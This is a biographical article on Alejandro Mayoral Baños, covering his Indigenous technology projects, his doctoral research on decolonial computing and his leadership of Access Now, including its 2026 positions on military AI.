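# Alejandro Mayoral Baños: Indigenous technology projects and the leadership of Access Now

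## His education, early work in Mexico and the organisation he now leads

Alejandro Mayoral Baños is a computer scientist, communication scholar and activist from Mexico City. He founded the Indigenous Friends Association (IFA), a Canadian not-for-profit that teaches technology skills to Indigenous youth, and is co-executive director of Access Now, an international digital rights organisation. He became its executive director on 1 October 2024 and has shared the post with Arzu Geybulla since January 2026. Access Now announced the joint leadership on 24 February 2026 in *Strengthening the foundation*. Its staff biography, *Alejandro Mayoral Baños*, still listed him as Co-Executive Director in June 2026.

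Digital rights are human rights, such as privacy, free expression and assembly, applied to digital technology. A government that cuts off the internet during a protest restricts speech and assembly. An agency that puts spyware on a journalist's phone invades the journalist's privacy and may expose sources. Access Now's stated mission is to extend and defend these rights for "people and communities at risk", its phrase for activists, journalists, marginalised groups and others likely to be targets.

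### What Access Now does

Brett Solomon co-founded Access Now in 2009 and ran it for fifteen years. The organisation had more than 140 staff when it announced Mayoral Baños's appointment in 2024. The figure of more than 70 in the World Economic Forum's undated profile, *Access Now*, is probably older. In November 2026 Access Now described its team as spread over five continents, with a presence in New York, San José in Costa Rica, Brussels, Berlin, Tunis, Delhi, Nairobi and Manila.

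Access Now's Digital Security Helpline assists human rights defenders around the clock. It also publishes guidance for people who receive Apple's threat notifications, which warn customers that attackers may be trying to compromise their devices, sometimes with spyware. Access Now also gives grants to grassroots and frontline organisations.

Access Now directs its policy work at governments and companies, including companies only indirectly connected to abuse. In autumn 2026 it graded governments in the Middle East and North Africa that shut down the internet during student exams, and it published proposals on openness in AI development. On 28 September it wrote to four pension funds about their investments in AE Industrial Partners, an investment firm that had bought the spyware vendor Paragon Solutions in 2024. Access Now was trying to use the funds' ability to question or withdraw the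 capital behind Paragon's owner, although they have no say over whose phones Paragon's clients break into.

Access Now also runs RightsCon, a summit on human rights and technology for activists, officials, companies and researchers. Mayoral Baños first attended in Toronto in 2018, at a friend's invitation. The following year he was on the programme in Tunis as a speaker and moderator for the IFA, a small community organisation. The Tunis summit was the first in the Middle East and North Africa, and the organisers expected more than 2,500 people and over 400 sessions. By the time *Meet Alejandro Mayoral Baños* (Gladstone, 2024) introduced him to the RightsCon community as Access Now's new head, he had taken part in six summits.

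### Veracruz and Magtayaní

In his doctoral dissertation, *Tech Anishinaabe Medicine Wheel* (2021), Mayoral Baños writes that his active work with Indigenous communities began in 2007. That year Obdulia Cotero, a nun he also describes as an Elder (a respected holder and teacher of a community's knowledge), invited him and a group of friends to join community projects in Veracruz, on Mexico's Gulf coast. The projects were in communities of the Totonac, an Indigenous people with their own language, in the municipalities of Papantla, Filomeno Mata and Mecatlán.

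Two years later the group's work became the basis of a non-profit called Magtayaní, which he translates from Totonac as "help in communal work". The International Youth Foundation's *Alejandro Mayoral Baños*, a profile of him as a grant recipient, dates the founding to 2007 and the legal registration, as Grupo Juvenil Magtayaní, AC, to 2009. The two accounts are broadly consistent, since the volunteering came first and the legal body followed. In 2024 Access Now credited him with 17 years of experience, a figure that counts from his first visits to Veracruz in 2007, four years before he finished his first degree.

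Mayoral Baños describes Magtayaní's projects only in general terms, as youth-driven work based on traditional values and economic solidarity schemes. The International Youth Foundation describes Magtayaní's aim as the "good-living" and sustainability of Indigenous communities. That wording echoes *buen vivir*, a Latin American idea of welfare as balance with one's community and nature.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Mexican schools moved abruptly to distance learning. Mayoral Baños warned that rural and Indigenous pupils would fall behind or drop out, and that the change had given teachers and parents extra duties. With money from the Global Youth Resilience fund, Magtayaní planned to train 30 secondary and high school teachers in Chiapas and Veracruz in digital teaching. It also planned a small pilot of an app called Pásame la Tarea ("pass me the homework") in three schools, and to test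 whether other schools could use it. The app was described as "co-designed", which probably means that teachers or pupils were to help design it. These were all targets at the start of the grant, and the Foundation's profile includes no results.

By then he had lived in Canada for some years, but he was still president of Magtayaní when Access Now appointed him.

He also takes part in the Totonac communities' ceremonies and dances, and has built relationships there through *compadrazgo*, a form of kinship that starts with godparenthood in the Catholic Church. Godparents, godchildren and the children's parents owe one another help with money, illness and spiritual needs, and the bonds can extend to whole communities. People there call him Lakgaxixiwa, "bearded man". He credits them with teaching him how to organise and sustain a communal project.

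### Degrees in Mexico City and Toronto

Mayoral Baños completed a bachelor's degree in computer science at La Salle University in Mexico City in 2011. In August 2014 he moved to Toronto, where he enrolled in the master's programme in Interdisciplinary Studies at York University. The following year Blu Waters, an Elder, and Ruth Koleszar-Green, a member of the university's Indigenous community, invited him to create what became the Indigenous Friends Platform, a mobile app for Indigenous students. He wrote his master's thesis, *Decolonizing Technology through a Tipi* (2016), about the app under the supervision of Stephen Y. Chen.

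He stayed with the subject for his doctorate in Communication and Culture, which York awarded in 2021. York ran the programme jointly with Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University). In his acknowledgements he thanks Koleszar-Green, Barbara Crow and Stéphane Couture as his supervisors. York's library record for his dissertation, *Tech Anishinaabe Medicine Wheel*, lists only Crow as advisor, possibly because the form has room only for a principal supervisor. York, the Becas MOB scholarship scheme and Mexico's national science council, CONACYT, helped pay for his seven years of graduate study.

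Two of his three supervisors had ties to what he was studying. Koleszar-Green had invited him to build the app, and he calls Crow one of the two "aunties" of the IFA. He had initiated the app and founded the association himself. He was much closer to his case than most doctoral committees would expect, and he concedes that readers may question his objectivity.

### How he explains his own position

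Mayoral Baños bases his reply on the research tradition he works in. Indigenous scholars such as Shawn Wilson and Margaret Kovach hold that knowledge grows out of relationships, so a researcher has to state who he is and to whom he answers. On this view, good research requires involvement with a community beyond any academic purpose. He therefore opens the dissertation with an account of himself.

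He identifies as an Indigenous person of Mixtec ancestry (the Mixtec are a people of southern Mexico) who has been adopted by Totonac communities. He rejects the label *mestizo*, or mixed, which he regards as a political invention of the Mexican state for assimilating Indigenous peoples. Access Now's biography of him, however, uses "Mixtec/mestizo". He writes that he is a guest on other peoples' land in Toronto. He takes this idea from Koleszar-Green's research, in which a guest must learn a territory's teachings and respect its protocols.

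Mayoral Baños's middle-class upbringing also gave him a better education, fluent English and the ability to find and win funding. He acknowledges that Indigenous peers in Mexico face violence and discrimination that he did not face in the same way. He lost some of this advantage in Canada, where he reports discrimination as an immigrant with an accent. He concludes that he should use his advantages to connect people who would not otherwise meet, and should leave the leadership of projects to Indigenous youth. Philip Cote, an Anishinaabe teacher, had told him that his responsibility was to stand between environments that cannot understand each other. The pairs Mayoral Baños lists include coding and traditional knowledge, developers and community members, and computer science and communication studies.

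He also discloses that he actively uses the products of Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, which many academics and activists in his area want people to avoid. He argues that a boycott without accompanying education would exclude Indigenous people again and leave digital development to a small group of technically skilled academics and activists. This is a fair argument against avoiding the products as a general policy, but it does not show that they are harmless to their users.

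As safeguards, he adopted five ethical principles for the research and gave the IFA ownership and control of everything the research produced. Most of the IFA's board members must be First Nations, Métis or Inuit, the three groups that Canada recognises as Indigenous. The ownership rule limits what he can do with the material, but it does less to address concerns about objectivity, because the IFA, which he founded and was then running, was not an independent judge of his app. As an insider's account, the dissertation is better evidence of what the builders intended and did than of how well the app worked.

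### Whether he is a scholar of science and technology studies

Much of Mayoral Baños's writing would fit within science and technology studies, the field that examines how science, technology and society shape one another. He argues that digital technologies are colonial in their design as well as their use, treats software engineering as a Western conception with a history, and devotes a chapter to what counts as infrastructure. This does not formally make him a member of the field. His doctorate is in communication and culture, and the library's record does not list "science and technology studies" among its keywords.

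People asked him several times during the doctorate which field his research belonged to, and he answered that it belonged to no single one. He called the work transdisciplinary, a term he takes from the physicist Basarab Nicolescu for research that moves between disciplines and beyond them. He combines Indigenous research methods and decolonial theory, especially that of the Argentinian thinker Walter Mignolo, with software engineering, intellectual property, mobile infrastructure and data management. He builds on work by Mustafa Ali, Anita Say Chan and others to connect decolonial thought with computing. He also criticises "information and communication technologies for development", a line of work that brings digital tools to poorer communities, because he thinks it commonly ignores local needs and Indigenous worldviews.

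While a doctoral candidate, he described himself more narrowly. *Alejandro Mayoral Banos* (2019), a RightsCon speaker biography, gives his research as "decolonial computing and digital decoloniality" and lists digital humanities, Indigenous media and Indigenous data sovereignty among the related areas. "Communication scholar" is therefore the safer label. His work overlaps with science and technology studies, but calling him a scholar of that field suggests a training or a post for which there is no evidence.

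There is no sign of any other university post either. When Access Now appointed him, it listed his roles as executive director of the IFA, president of Magtayaní and founding board member of the Indigenous Tech Circle. Access Now and Tech Policy Press, an online publication he has written for, have both called him an "activist and academic", but "academic" seems to refer to his training and writing. The University of Kentucky's research database lists one of his publications but shows no position for him there. The main honour in his biographies is from Ashoka, an organisation that supports social entrepreneurs, which made him a Fellow in 2023.

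His main scholarly publications are the two theses and a peer-reviewed chapter, *Decolonizing Technology* (2018), in the collection *Youth Mediations and Affective Relations* (pp. 33–51). The chapter covers the ethical, social and technical sides of making the app, including his conversations with Elders. All three works study the same project, which he helped make. Since joining Access Now he has addressed a wider public, starting with a 16 January 2025 essay on what he called the "black snakes" threatening digital rights.

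## The Indigenous Friends app, the association and the design principles he drew from them

The app behind both of Mayoral Baños's theses began with his visit to York University's Centre for Aboriginal Student Services on 15 January 2015. He had been in Toronto for five months, felt isolated and had no thesis topic. His supervisors had suggested he return to the Totonac communities, but his scholarships required him to stay in Canada. Elder Blu Waters and Ruth Koleszar-Green told him that many Indigenous students at York were in a similar position, having left distant communities to study in a big city. Websites and Facebook pages already described the centre's services, but Waters pointed out that most of the students had no laptop and that an app could give them support and teachings on their phones. Mayoral Baños put down tobacco as an offering, and he considers that day the app's birth.

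### From a conversation to a working app

He had never made a mobile app. After a half-hour phone call with a developer back home, he spent the summer of 2015 learning from books, videos and online forums. Over eight months he held four sharing circles, in which each person speaks in turn, and twenty conversations with students, staff and faculty. He handed out printed screens for people to draw on. Many said they felt excluded at a university whose rules and habits differed from those at home. They wanted information about campus resources, a way to find one another, and guidance from peers and Elders.

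He then needed a method for developing the software. Software teams commonly use "waterfall", which finishes each stage before starting the next, or "agile", which works in short cycles. He thought neither matched the way Indigenous people share knowledge, and that neither usually included rules of conduct for the finished space. Students at the centre learned their teachings largely through ceremony, and the raising of a Cree tipi had been central for him that year. In his master's thesis, Mayoral Baños based a software development method on knowledge of the tipi. He thought a tipi resembled software in that people carry it with them, as they do a phone, its makers adapt it to the materials at hand, and those who enter it accept its rules.

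The method has seven steps, beginning with an offering and a prayer to the ancestors. Selecting the poles represents choosing the platforms and development kit, placing the tripod represents finding the balance, and positioning the other poles represents building the features. The canvas corresponds to the app's logo, the crossbars to a system of roles, and the door and lining to the access code and privacy policy.

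Some of these steps are ordinary engineering decisions with different names. Selecting the poles, for example, is a choice between programming frameworks, and it involves the same trade-offs whatever it is called. The ceremony seems to have influenced the roles and the door more, because it gave the designers existing rules about who may enter a shared space and who looks after it.

Apple rejected the first submission in February 2016. The app reached both Apple's and Google's stores on 17 March.

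### How a rule of the tipi became a rule of the app

The app's terms of use follow tipi protocols, according to Future of Good's *This social enterprise is building Indigenous ethical systems into digital tools*, an article from around the launch of the third version. One of these protocols is that people who have been inside a tipi may not repeat what others said there. Software cannot enforce such a rule directly, since anyone who reads a message can repeat it, but it can control who reads the message.

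The first sign-up screen let anyone register. Community members who tested it objected that strangers could join and harass them. After a long negotiation with Apple, the developers added a screen for entering a "student tag", a free code that Indigenous centres at universities would distribute. The centres already had protocols for deciding who could enter their rooms, and they applied these to the app. Non-Indigenous allies could also receive a code.

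Members then pointed out that some Indigenous users might be sexist or racist too. Mayoral Baños and the community responded by giving every user a virtual clan, or a colour group for Inuit users, with specific duties. The Wolf and Bear clans watch the public areas and receive reports of threats. Elders and Knowledge Keepers belong to the Eagle and Owl clans and take care of the teachings, while Beavers fix bugs. No single role in the app has all the permissions that an administrator's account normally would.

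The third version no longer required users to be students. To join, a newcomer needed an existing user's help or had to answer a questionnaire written by Indigenous youth. Mayoral Baños told Future of Good that the questionnaire was exceedingly difficult for non-Indigenous people to pass.

A questionnaire that tests cultural knowledge could shut out people still finding out where they came from, for whom the original registration form had an "unknown" option. The student tags had a similar weakness. In *Decolonizing Devices*, her interview with Mayoral Baños, Creyke observes that some displaced Indigenous students feel unsafe in campus Indigenous centres because others there may expect them to know their culture and language. He told her that digital spaces would never be completely safe, although they could be safer.

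He handled the teachings themselves differently, using a notice from Local Contexts, a project by Jane Anderson and Kim Christen. The project provides labels and notices for Traditional Knowledge, the teachings and practices that a community holds and passes on. On Anderson's recommendation, he added the notice to the sign-up page, home page, events, forums and frequently asked questions on 24 October 2017. It informs readers that community members protect the material, but it has no legal force.

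### Why the association owns the app

A *Toronto Star* article in August 2016 brought enquiries from at least 13 colleges and universities. The institutions did not want to sign an agreement with an individual, but Mayoral Baños was the sole legal owner of the software and its data. His ownership also exposed a limit of the clans, which divided power among users but could not stop the owner of the code and database from overriding them.

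He and York's Indigenous community considered five arrangements and had rejected all of them by May 2017:

- A single First Nation could own the app, but its users came from many nations, and some distrusted their band councils.
- The Assembly of First Nations, a national political body, would probably give it low priority.
- An existing not-for-profit might put it under non-Indigenous control.
- York could own it, but would treat it as a research asset and could not guarantee that the community would control it.
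- York could distribute it, but Mayoral Baños would remain the owner and the university would probably commercialise it.

Instead, they created a new organisation, the Indigenous Friends Association (IFA), on 1 September 2017, and it received the copyright. Its first board consisted of Waters, Koleszar-Green, the students Stefan Piercey and McKenzie Toulouse, Stephen Chen and Mayoral Baños. The board must have a First Nations, Métis and Inuit majority, and Mayoral Baños, as an Indigenous person from Mexico, does not count towards it. The rule prevents him from outvoting the people the app serves, though as founder and executive director he would still have had a great deal of influence.

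Universities remained hard to recruit after incorporation. In the summer of 2018 the team approached other institutions in Ontario, but in at least four cases their procedures blocked a partnership. Indigenous student services often had neither the money nor the authority to sign up. The same summer Piercey and another key collaborator left, and Waters was often away at the national inquiry into missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls.

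### INDIGital and the results he reports

The IFA had more success with teaching. An Ontario Trillium Foundation grant, approved in March 2018 with YWCA Canada as mentor organisation, paid for a developer and an engagement coordinator. In January 2019 the federal Canada Service Corps approved a grant five times as large to train 100 young people in digital skills. Participants in Sagamok First Nation named the programme INDIGital. Lluvia Machuca-Ruelas, a Zapotec woman whom the IFA had hired as its manager, led the development of the curriculum. It began with land teachings and community history, moved on to programming logic and design, and ended with a community project. The IFA also provided food and childcare.

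Mayoral Baños gives figures for the first four courses:

| Place | Course began | Started | Finished |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Sagamok First Nation | August 2019 | 29 | 26 |
| Prince Albert | September 2019 | 29 | 27 |
| Regina | November 2019 | 28 | 22 |
| Toronto | February 2020 | 20 | 12 |

In total, 106 people started and 87 finished (82 per cent), which is a good completion rate for a course of about three weeks. He also reports that eight participants in Regina applied to return to high school or begin post-secondary study, but does not report how many enrolled or later found technical work. The figures also cannot be used to separate the effect of the cultural teaching from that of the free meals and childcare, which participants said had helped them concentrate.

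The app's record is weaker. While the Trillium grant was running, he told Creyke that 105 Indigenous members and allies around York used it. A student redesign had produced version 2 in September 2017, and the team added trivia and bingo in 2019 because students wanted something more entertaining. When the IFA reviewed its work in late 2019 and early 2020, it found that sign-ups were growing slowly and that users engaged little after joining. INDIGital participants were not joining because the app was only for post-secondary students. Version 3 was meant to fix this by admitting Indigenous youth aged 16 and over. It also added "sharing circles", in which users answer a question with a short recording.

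By then the IFA was also building an app for an Indigenous employment organisation in the Niagara region, and the federal government had funded INDIGital for another year. Mayoral Baños received an Ashoka Fellowship in 2023, but the fellowship is not an evaluation of how the Indigenous Friends app helped its users.

### The argument that technology is colonial by design

The dissertation places this experience within a larger argument about coloniality, by which Mayoral Baños means the imposition of one people's knowledge and culture on another, which can continue after colonial government has ended. Digital coloniality is the same power exercised through data and through the software, infrastructure and institutions that produce digital spaces. Many critics focus on how digital tools are used, such as for state surveillance or for companies' profit from personal data. He accepts those criticisms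 and adds that the tools are colonial in their design, so a community can benefit from them without making them any less colonial.

He cites the standard guide to software engineering as evidence. It sorts the field into fifteen areas of knowledge, and its contributors came from 33 countries, but 45 per cent were based in the United States. He argues that the standard methods leave out culture, put the individual user before the community and aim at profit and performance. Some of his support is old, such as the 2002 source he uses for the claim that most software is in English.

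His most concrete case comes from Mexico, where in 2017 María de Jesús Patricio Martínez, an Indigenous woman seeking to run for president as an independent, needed 866,593 signatures. The electoral institute required her volunteers to collect them with an app that photographed each supporter and their identity card. She complained that the app needed expensive phones, strong light and an internet connection, all scarce in many of the communities where she campaigned. In November her team reported that 45 per cent of the signatures could not be uploaded. She finished with 248,115 signatures.

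This is good evidence that designers can exclude people by assuming conditions those people do not have. It is less clear that the app decided the outcome. If the 45 per cent failure rate had held throughout and every lost signature had counted, she would have had about 451,000, still far short. That figure leaves out signatures that volunteers never collected because the app was so slow. The same design would also have failed poor rural voters who were not Indigenous, so calling it colonial depends on the history that left Indigenous communities with poor connections and no say in the design. Mayoral Baños does include this history, but much of his argument then depends on it.

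The mobile telephone networks that communities run in Oaxaca raise a further difficulty. He counts them as decolonial, but their equipment uses GSM, an ordinary mobile phone standard. If standard equipment can support a decolonial network, ownership and control seem to matter more than the technical design. He could reasonably answer that his idea of infrastructure includes the organisations around a machine, but this makes "colonial by design" a weaker claim than it first appears, since a community could change the design by changing the owner.

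### Four principles for doing it differently

Mayoral Baños organises his alternative around the Anishinaabe Medicine Wheel, a circle whose four directions stand for the spiritual, emotional, physical and intellectual sides of a being, which must stay in balance. He got the idea of treating an app as such a being from David McNab, a Métis historian who said at the master's defence in June 2016 that the app had a Spirit and that the whole community needed to care for it. Mayoral Baños then assigned one part of the technology to each direction.

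Software is in the east. A "digital software braid" weaves Indigenous knowledge into the process of making a program, as the tipi method did, whereas many projects only add Indigenous content to a finished product.

The south concerns Indigenous presence in digital spaces. In his 2018 chapter, Mayoral Baños named four values: presence, caring, sharing and orality. The app supported presence through profiles that let people name their own nation, caring through contact with Elders, sharing through resources and events, and orality through the recordings added later. The dissertation adds land to these values. Several people he spoke to doubted that a screen could convey it, and Waters said people still need to touch and smell the land. He concludes that an app should send people back to the land and support its defence.

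He puts infrastructure in the west, and he counts the community and its organisation as infrastructure, as well as phones and servers. His example is the IFA, which gave users' representatives legal control over the software.

In the north, Indigenous data sovereignty means the right of Indigenous peoples to govern data and knowledge that come from them or concern them. Mayoral Baños draws on two sets of principles, OCAP and CARE. OCAP, from the First Nations Information Governance Centre, stands for ownership, control, access and possession. A First Nation owns its information collectively, decides how others collect and use it, can obtain it, and holds it physically or through a body it controls. CARE stands for collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. It requires that a use of data benefit the people concerned and respect their authority, so a project could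 publish data openly and lawfully and still not meet the CARE principles.

The app shows how hard it is to satisfy OCAP. Mayoral Baños decided against using York's servers because the university's policies would have limited the IFA's control. In March 2018 the team moved the database from American cloud services to CloudA, a service with servers in Canada. This brought the data under Canadian jurisdiction and strengthened the IFA's control, but an outside company still held the servers.

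He also separates "decolonial computing" from "digital decoloniality", terms that appear to correspond to the two halves of his argument. Decolonial computing deals with how people conceive and build technology, and he finds earlier, more theoretical accounts of it too limited for Indigenous communities. On that reading, it includes the tipi method. Digital decoloniality seems to cover the wider use of digital tools against colonial power. It would include the thousands of people who "checked in" at the Standing Rock reservation in 2016 on Facebook, a tool he regards as colonial, to confuse the authorities during protests against an oil pipeline.

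### How far the evidence goes

The dissertation draws on eight recorded or noted talking circles between 2017 and 2020, individual conversations in May 2020, Mayoral Baños's journals, and 11 comments that users sent through the app in three and a half years. These sources provide little evidence of the app's effects. At least six of the people he quotes from the May 2020 conversations had built, staffed or governed the project. Faith Desmoulin, whom he presents as a user, liked the notifications and the bingo. Toulouse said the app had helped her feel supported, but she was also on the board. He did not measure isolation or wellbeing before and after use, or compare users with other students. His claim that the app can support healing is therefore a hypothesis, as he sometimes acknowledges in more careful wording.

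His relational view of research justifies his taking part in the project he studied, but it does not fill the gap in the evidence. Someone outside the IFA could have helped to fill it by interviewing students who signed up and then stopped using the app.

Mayoral Baños also arrived at the four principles after the fact, when he reread his notes in 2019 and noticed that the stages of development resembled the directions of the wheel. His account has six stages, and he places the first conversation and INDIGital outside the four. The wheel works well as a checklist of things a project might neglect, but the app's history does not show that a project has to develop in this order or that four is the right number.

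Another objection is that he merges the traditions of distinct peoples: a Cree ceremony, an Anishinaabe wheel and the Mi'kmaq idea of "Two-Eyed Seeing", which joins Indigenous and Western ways of knowing. He answers that people from many nations meet in the same digital spaces, as they do at York, and that Elders and Knowledge Keepers there taught him these traditions. He says his method is not universal and asks others not to reuse the teachings without following the communities' protocols. This answer seems sufficient for the York app but less so for anyone who wants to adopt the framework elsewhere, particularly as Brian Outinen, one of his teachers, warned that fully understanding the wheel requires the Ojibwe language.

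The app's history also partly supports his argument against simply boycotting the large technology companies. The IFA reduced its dependence on them by removing Google's Firebase database service in June 2020, but it still needed Apple's and Google's app stores to reach people's phones. The community had also already had to negotiate with Apple over access to its own online space.

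## His appointment at Access Now and his stated priorities, including AI

Mayoral Baños was still running the IFA when Brett Solomon stepped down as Access Now's executive director on 19 July 2024. Joe Steele, the chief operating officer, filled the post until Mayoral Baños started on 1 October.

A Transition Committee of board co-chairs and staff from around the world led the search. Access Now reported that the board's vote was unanimous and that the staff who took part in the interviews fully supported the choice. Arzu Geybulla, who now shares the job with Mayoral Baños, was a co-chair of the board at the time and presumably helped select him.

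Speaking for the board, Geybulla cited Mayoral Baños's activist, entrepreneurial, technical and academic experience and his commitment to underserved communities. Solomon also cited his versatility, "lived experience" and personal values. Their comments give little idea of what the board expected him to change, and neither mentioned experience of managing an organisation the size of Access Now, which was far larger than the IFA. Mayoral Baños said he wanted to put people and communities at risk at the centre of digital rights and to help steer changes in technology in "an ethical and sustainable direction".

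He already knew Access Now through RightsCon. A year after attending the Toronto summit as an ordinary participant, he moderated a "Solve My Problem" session in Tunis on Indigenous data sovereignty. He later co-led the summit's Indigenous Working Group and served on its programme committee. He had therefore seen RightsCon both as the head of a small organisation trying to be heard and as someone helping to plan the programme. Gladstone, RightsCon's director, credits his work with a "significant increase" in Indigenous participation, but she gives no figures and was introducing the new head of her own organisation. In November 2024 he went to Taipei with her team to see the venue for the next summit and meet officials and local civil society groups.

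### Solomon's advice to the movement

Solomon (2024), in *A pathway forward for digital rights*, advised campaigners to base technology policy on international human rights law rather than "ethics", which he considered too subjective. He wanted people at risk to speak for themselves, and he favoured alliances with unlikely partners when both sides opposed the same law or product. He also advised activists to judge their work by outcomes, such as a decision maker's change of mind, rather than outputs, such as a well-produced report. He asked why campaign groups still wrote joint letters after hearing that most companies threw them away.

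Solomon told funders to stop writing strategies and release money. He called for bans on commercial spyware and on biometric surveillance (tracking people by their faces or other bodily features) in public spaces. He also advised activists to pressure technology companies' investors, as Access Now later did with its letters to pension funds.

### The six "black snakes"

On 16 January 2025, Access Now published Mayoral Baños's essay on the threats to the movement, *Tackling the “black snakes” undermining digital rights worldwide*. He takes the image from a prophecy of the Lakota and Dakota, related Indigenous peoples of the North American plains, that a black snake would cross the land and bring destruction to the people, their way of life and their environment. During the Standing Rock protests of 2016, opponents of the Dakota Access oil pipeline identified it as the snake. Mayoral Baños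 also sees the prophecy as a call to unite and protect sacred places.

He credits the two peoples but names no individual teacher, although in his dissertation he was careful to say which Elders had taught him what. He uses the image mainly to argue that the threats are connected and that nobody can deal with them one at a time. It works less well as a guide to action, because inflation and a change in grantmakers' priorities don't have an owner or a route that protesters can block, as a pipeline does.

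The essay covers six threats:

| "Black snake" | Claimed cause | Harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking resources | Inflation, the cost of fairer pay, and grantmakers who reduce, pause or rethink funding while demand grows | Hiring freezes, layoffs, programme cuts and closures | None |
| Data colonialism | Governments that want control and large technology companies that want profit | Monitoring, repression and exploitation of people's personal lives | None, beyond saying that civil society must address it |
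| Backsliding on rights | Laws against online speech and LGBTQ+ people, restrictions on grassroots groups, abusive lawsuits and hostile platforms | Discrimination, criminalisation, violence and isolation | "Immediate global attention" and accountability |
| Atrocities and war crimes | Oppressive regimes that use technology to surveil and censor, AI targeting of airstrikes, and internet shutdowns | Worse crises, with less information reaching people who could respond | None |
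| AI | Rapid development without rights-based oversight | Bias, mass surveillance and unaccountable decisions | Advocacy for responsible development and protective policies |
| Climate | Data centres, mining for minerals and electronic waste | Carbon emissions, heavy use of power and water, and strained ecosystems | Cooperation between grassroots groups and policymakers that draws on local environmental knowledge |

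His climate remedy is the most specific, since he states who should work with whom and what each could contribute, but he proposes no law, target or project. His remedies for AI and for backsliding on rights are calls to act, and he ends the essay with a general appeal for collaboration and mutual support. That may be all one should expect of a new year's message from someone three and a half months into the job.

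The gap matters most on funding, where he describes the damage in detail. Solomon had already given funders a short list of things to do, including paying for organisations' core activities and committing for the long term. Mayoral Baños also calls all six threats "external", but organisations choose to take on the cost of fairer pay, usually for good reasons. He wrote before the US government froze foreign aid later that month.

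### Data colonialism

Mayoral Baños uses the term "data colonialism" to mean that governments and companies repeat colonial extraction and oppression when they control and exploit personal and communal data. Where colonial powers took physical resources, labour and knowledge, governments and companies now take records of human experience. Governments use these records to monitor and suppress dissent, and companies use them to make money. He cites Solomon's view that governments treat digital technology as a tool of control.

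This argument is narrower than his dissertation's account of digital coloniality, in which he described the technology's design as itself colonial. It is also easier to defend, because he only has to show who takes the data and what they do with it.

The comparison with colonialism has limits. People who lose their land can no longer live on it or farm it, whereas people whose data a company copies still have the data but lose control over what others learn about them and do with that information. The term also covers both corporate data collection and government surveillance, which may need different solutions. A data protection law can restrict what a company collects, but a government that wants to watch its critics can exempt its own security agencies. Solomon's preferred rule, data minimisation, would help in both cases, because collecting only the data a task requires leaves less to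 misuse.

Mayoral Baños does not mention Indigenous data sovereignty in the essay, which is surprising because it is a direct response to data colonialism and he had worked on it for years. He returned to the subject six days later in an interview with the podcast network Ghost Island Media (2025).

### His views on AI

One of the six entries is about AI, but Mayoral Baños also discusses it in the entries on rights, atrocities and climate. He says AI offers both opportunities and risks, but writes almost entirely about the risks.

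His first concern is that AI can perpetuate human biases against marginalised groups. He gives no example, but Solomon, who made the same criticism, cited facial recognition systems that assume there are only two genders and voice recognition systems that guess a speaker's age or emotional state. A person who does not fit such an assumption gets a wrong result each time, and the result is harder to dispute because computers seem neutral.

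Mayoral Baños writes that biometric databases and AI-driven monitoring let governments enforce discriminatory laws, including laws against LGBTQ+ people, with "devastating precision". Such laws become more dangerous when software can search a whole population's faces or messages, because police are no longer limited to the people they happen to catch. LGBTQ+ people often depend on online platforms to organise and find support, so they cannot easily protect themselves by staying offline. He also expects authoritarian governments to use AI to tighten their control over citizens in general.

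He also objects to AI making "critical decisions without transparency or accountability". He does not define a critical decision in the essay. Solomon's examples included hiring, predictive policing, border control and access to public spaces. In such cases the person affected may not know the reason for the decision, and the officials responsible may blame the software.

Mayoral Baños devotes one sentence to AI targeting of airstrikes in Gaza, and he does not name a system or explain how the military used it. The environmental harms he lists are the "vast amounts of power and water" that generative AI consumes, the mining for computer materials, and the waste from discarded computers. He gives no figures for these harms and does not weigh them against the environmental monitoring and more efficient use of resources that he lists among the benefits of digital technology.

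These concerns are all plausible, but the essay lists them with little evidence. Most AI companies could endorse its recommendation, "responsible AI development and policies that protect human rights", without changing anything. Mayoral Baños does not say which uses a government should forbid, who should check a system before its release, or what a person harmed by one should be able to claim. Solomon's proposed ban on biometric surveillance in public spaces was much easier to turn into law.

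In an interview with Ghost Island Media on 22 January 2025 about digital authoritarianism, data governance and AI, Mayoral Baños recommended the CARE principles for Indigenous data and the Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group. The programme's notes list the working group under approaches to creating AI models for Indigenous people. He seems to want Indigenous communities to have AI on their own terms, which would fit his earlier argument against boycotting the large technology companies.

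He appears to have published little on AI since then. As of June 2026, his Access Now staff profile listed the "black snakes" essay as his only post. His Tech Policy Press contributor page contains only a biography, and no later article or talk by him on AI was found.

He has also made no known statement on whether people could lose control of advanced AI, whether AI could cause human extinction, or whether developers should pause their work. The essay shows which harms he chose to write about in January 2025, but readers cannot infer his position on the harms he left out.

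### Access Now's positions on AI in 2026

Access Now has been much more specific about AI than Mayoral Baños, its co-executive director. Its general position, set out in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, is that governments and companies should create binding, enforceable global rules for AI rooted in human rights law. The statements below are also the organisation's. Mayoral Baños shares responsibility for them as one of its two leaders, but other staff presented them, and they are not evidence of his own reasoning.

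#### The Anthropic case

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, sued the US Department of War in March 2026. The department had designated the company a national security "supply chain risk" after it refused to remove its restrictions on using Claude in lethal autonomous weapons. Access Now and three other groups filed a brief that month supporting neither side, as Tech Justice Law's *Statement* (2026) announced. They filed another on 24 June, joined by SOMO, a Dutch centre that researches multinational corporations.

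The June filing, Tech Justice Law Project's *Brief of Amici Curiae Human Rights and Technology Justice Organizations* (2026), deals with weapons that are not fully autonomous. Maven Smart System, a US military targeting system, relied on Claude. The groups say that such systems shorten the "kill chain", the process of identifying, tracking and killing a target, from days or weeks to seconds. The laws of war require attackers to distinguish military from civilian targets, to keep civilian harm proportionate to the military advantage, and to attack only when necessary. The groups argue that nobody can make these judgements in seconds. A strike may therefore be illegal even if a human approves it, and Anthropic's refusal to permit full autonomy would not make it legal.

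Much of this depends on what officers do with the time AI saves. A system could gather intelligence faster and leave the legal review as long as before. The groups answer that a proper review would use up most of the time saved, so the military can keep its speed only by skipping the review. They also cite Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on fast attacks. This is good reason to suspect that reviews are inadequate, but it does not establish what happened before any particular strike. The groups also cite the bombing of a girls' school in Iran, but the reported cause was outdated targeting data, which does not show that Claude selected the school.

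They asked the court to remind both parties of the legal limits on military AI. The request was ambitious because the judge, Rita Lin, had already written that the case was not about the public policy question of AI's role in war. Michael De Dora, Access Now's US advocacy manager, gave the organisation's view in Tech Justice Law's *Tech and Human Rights Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026): "Accountability cannot and should not be automated away."

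#### A halt to AI in military targeting

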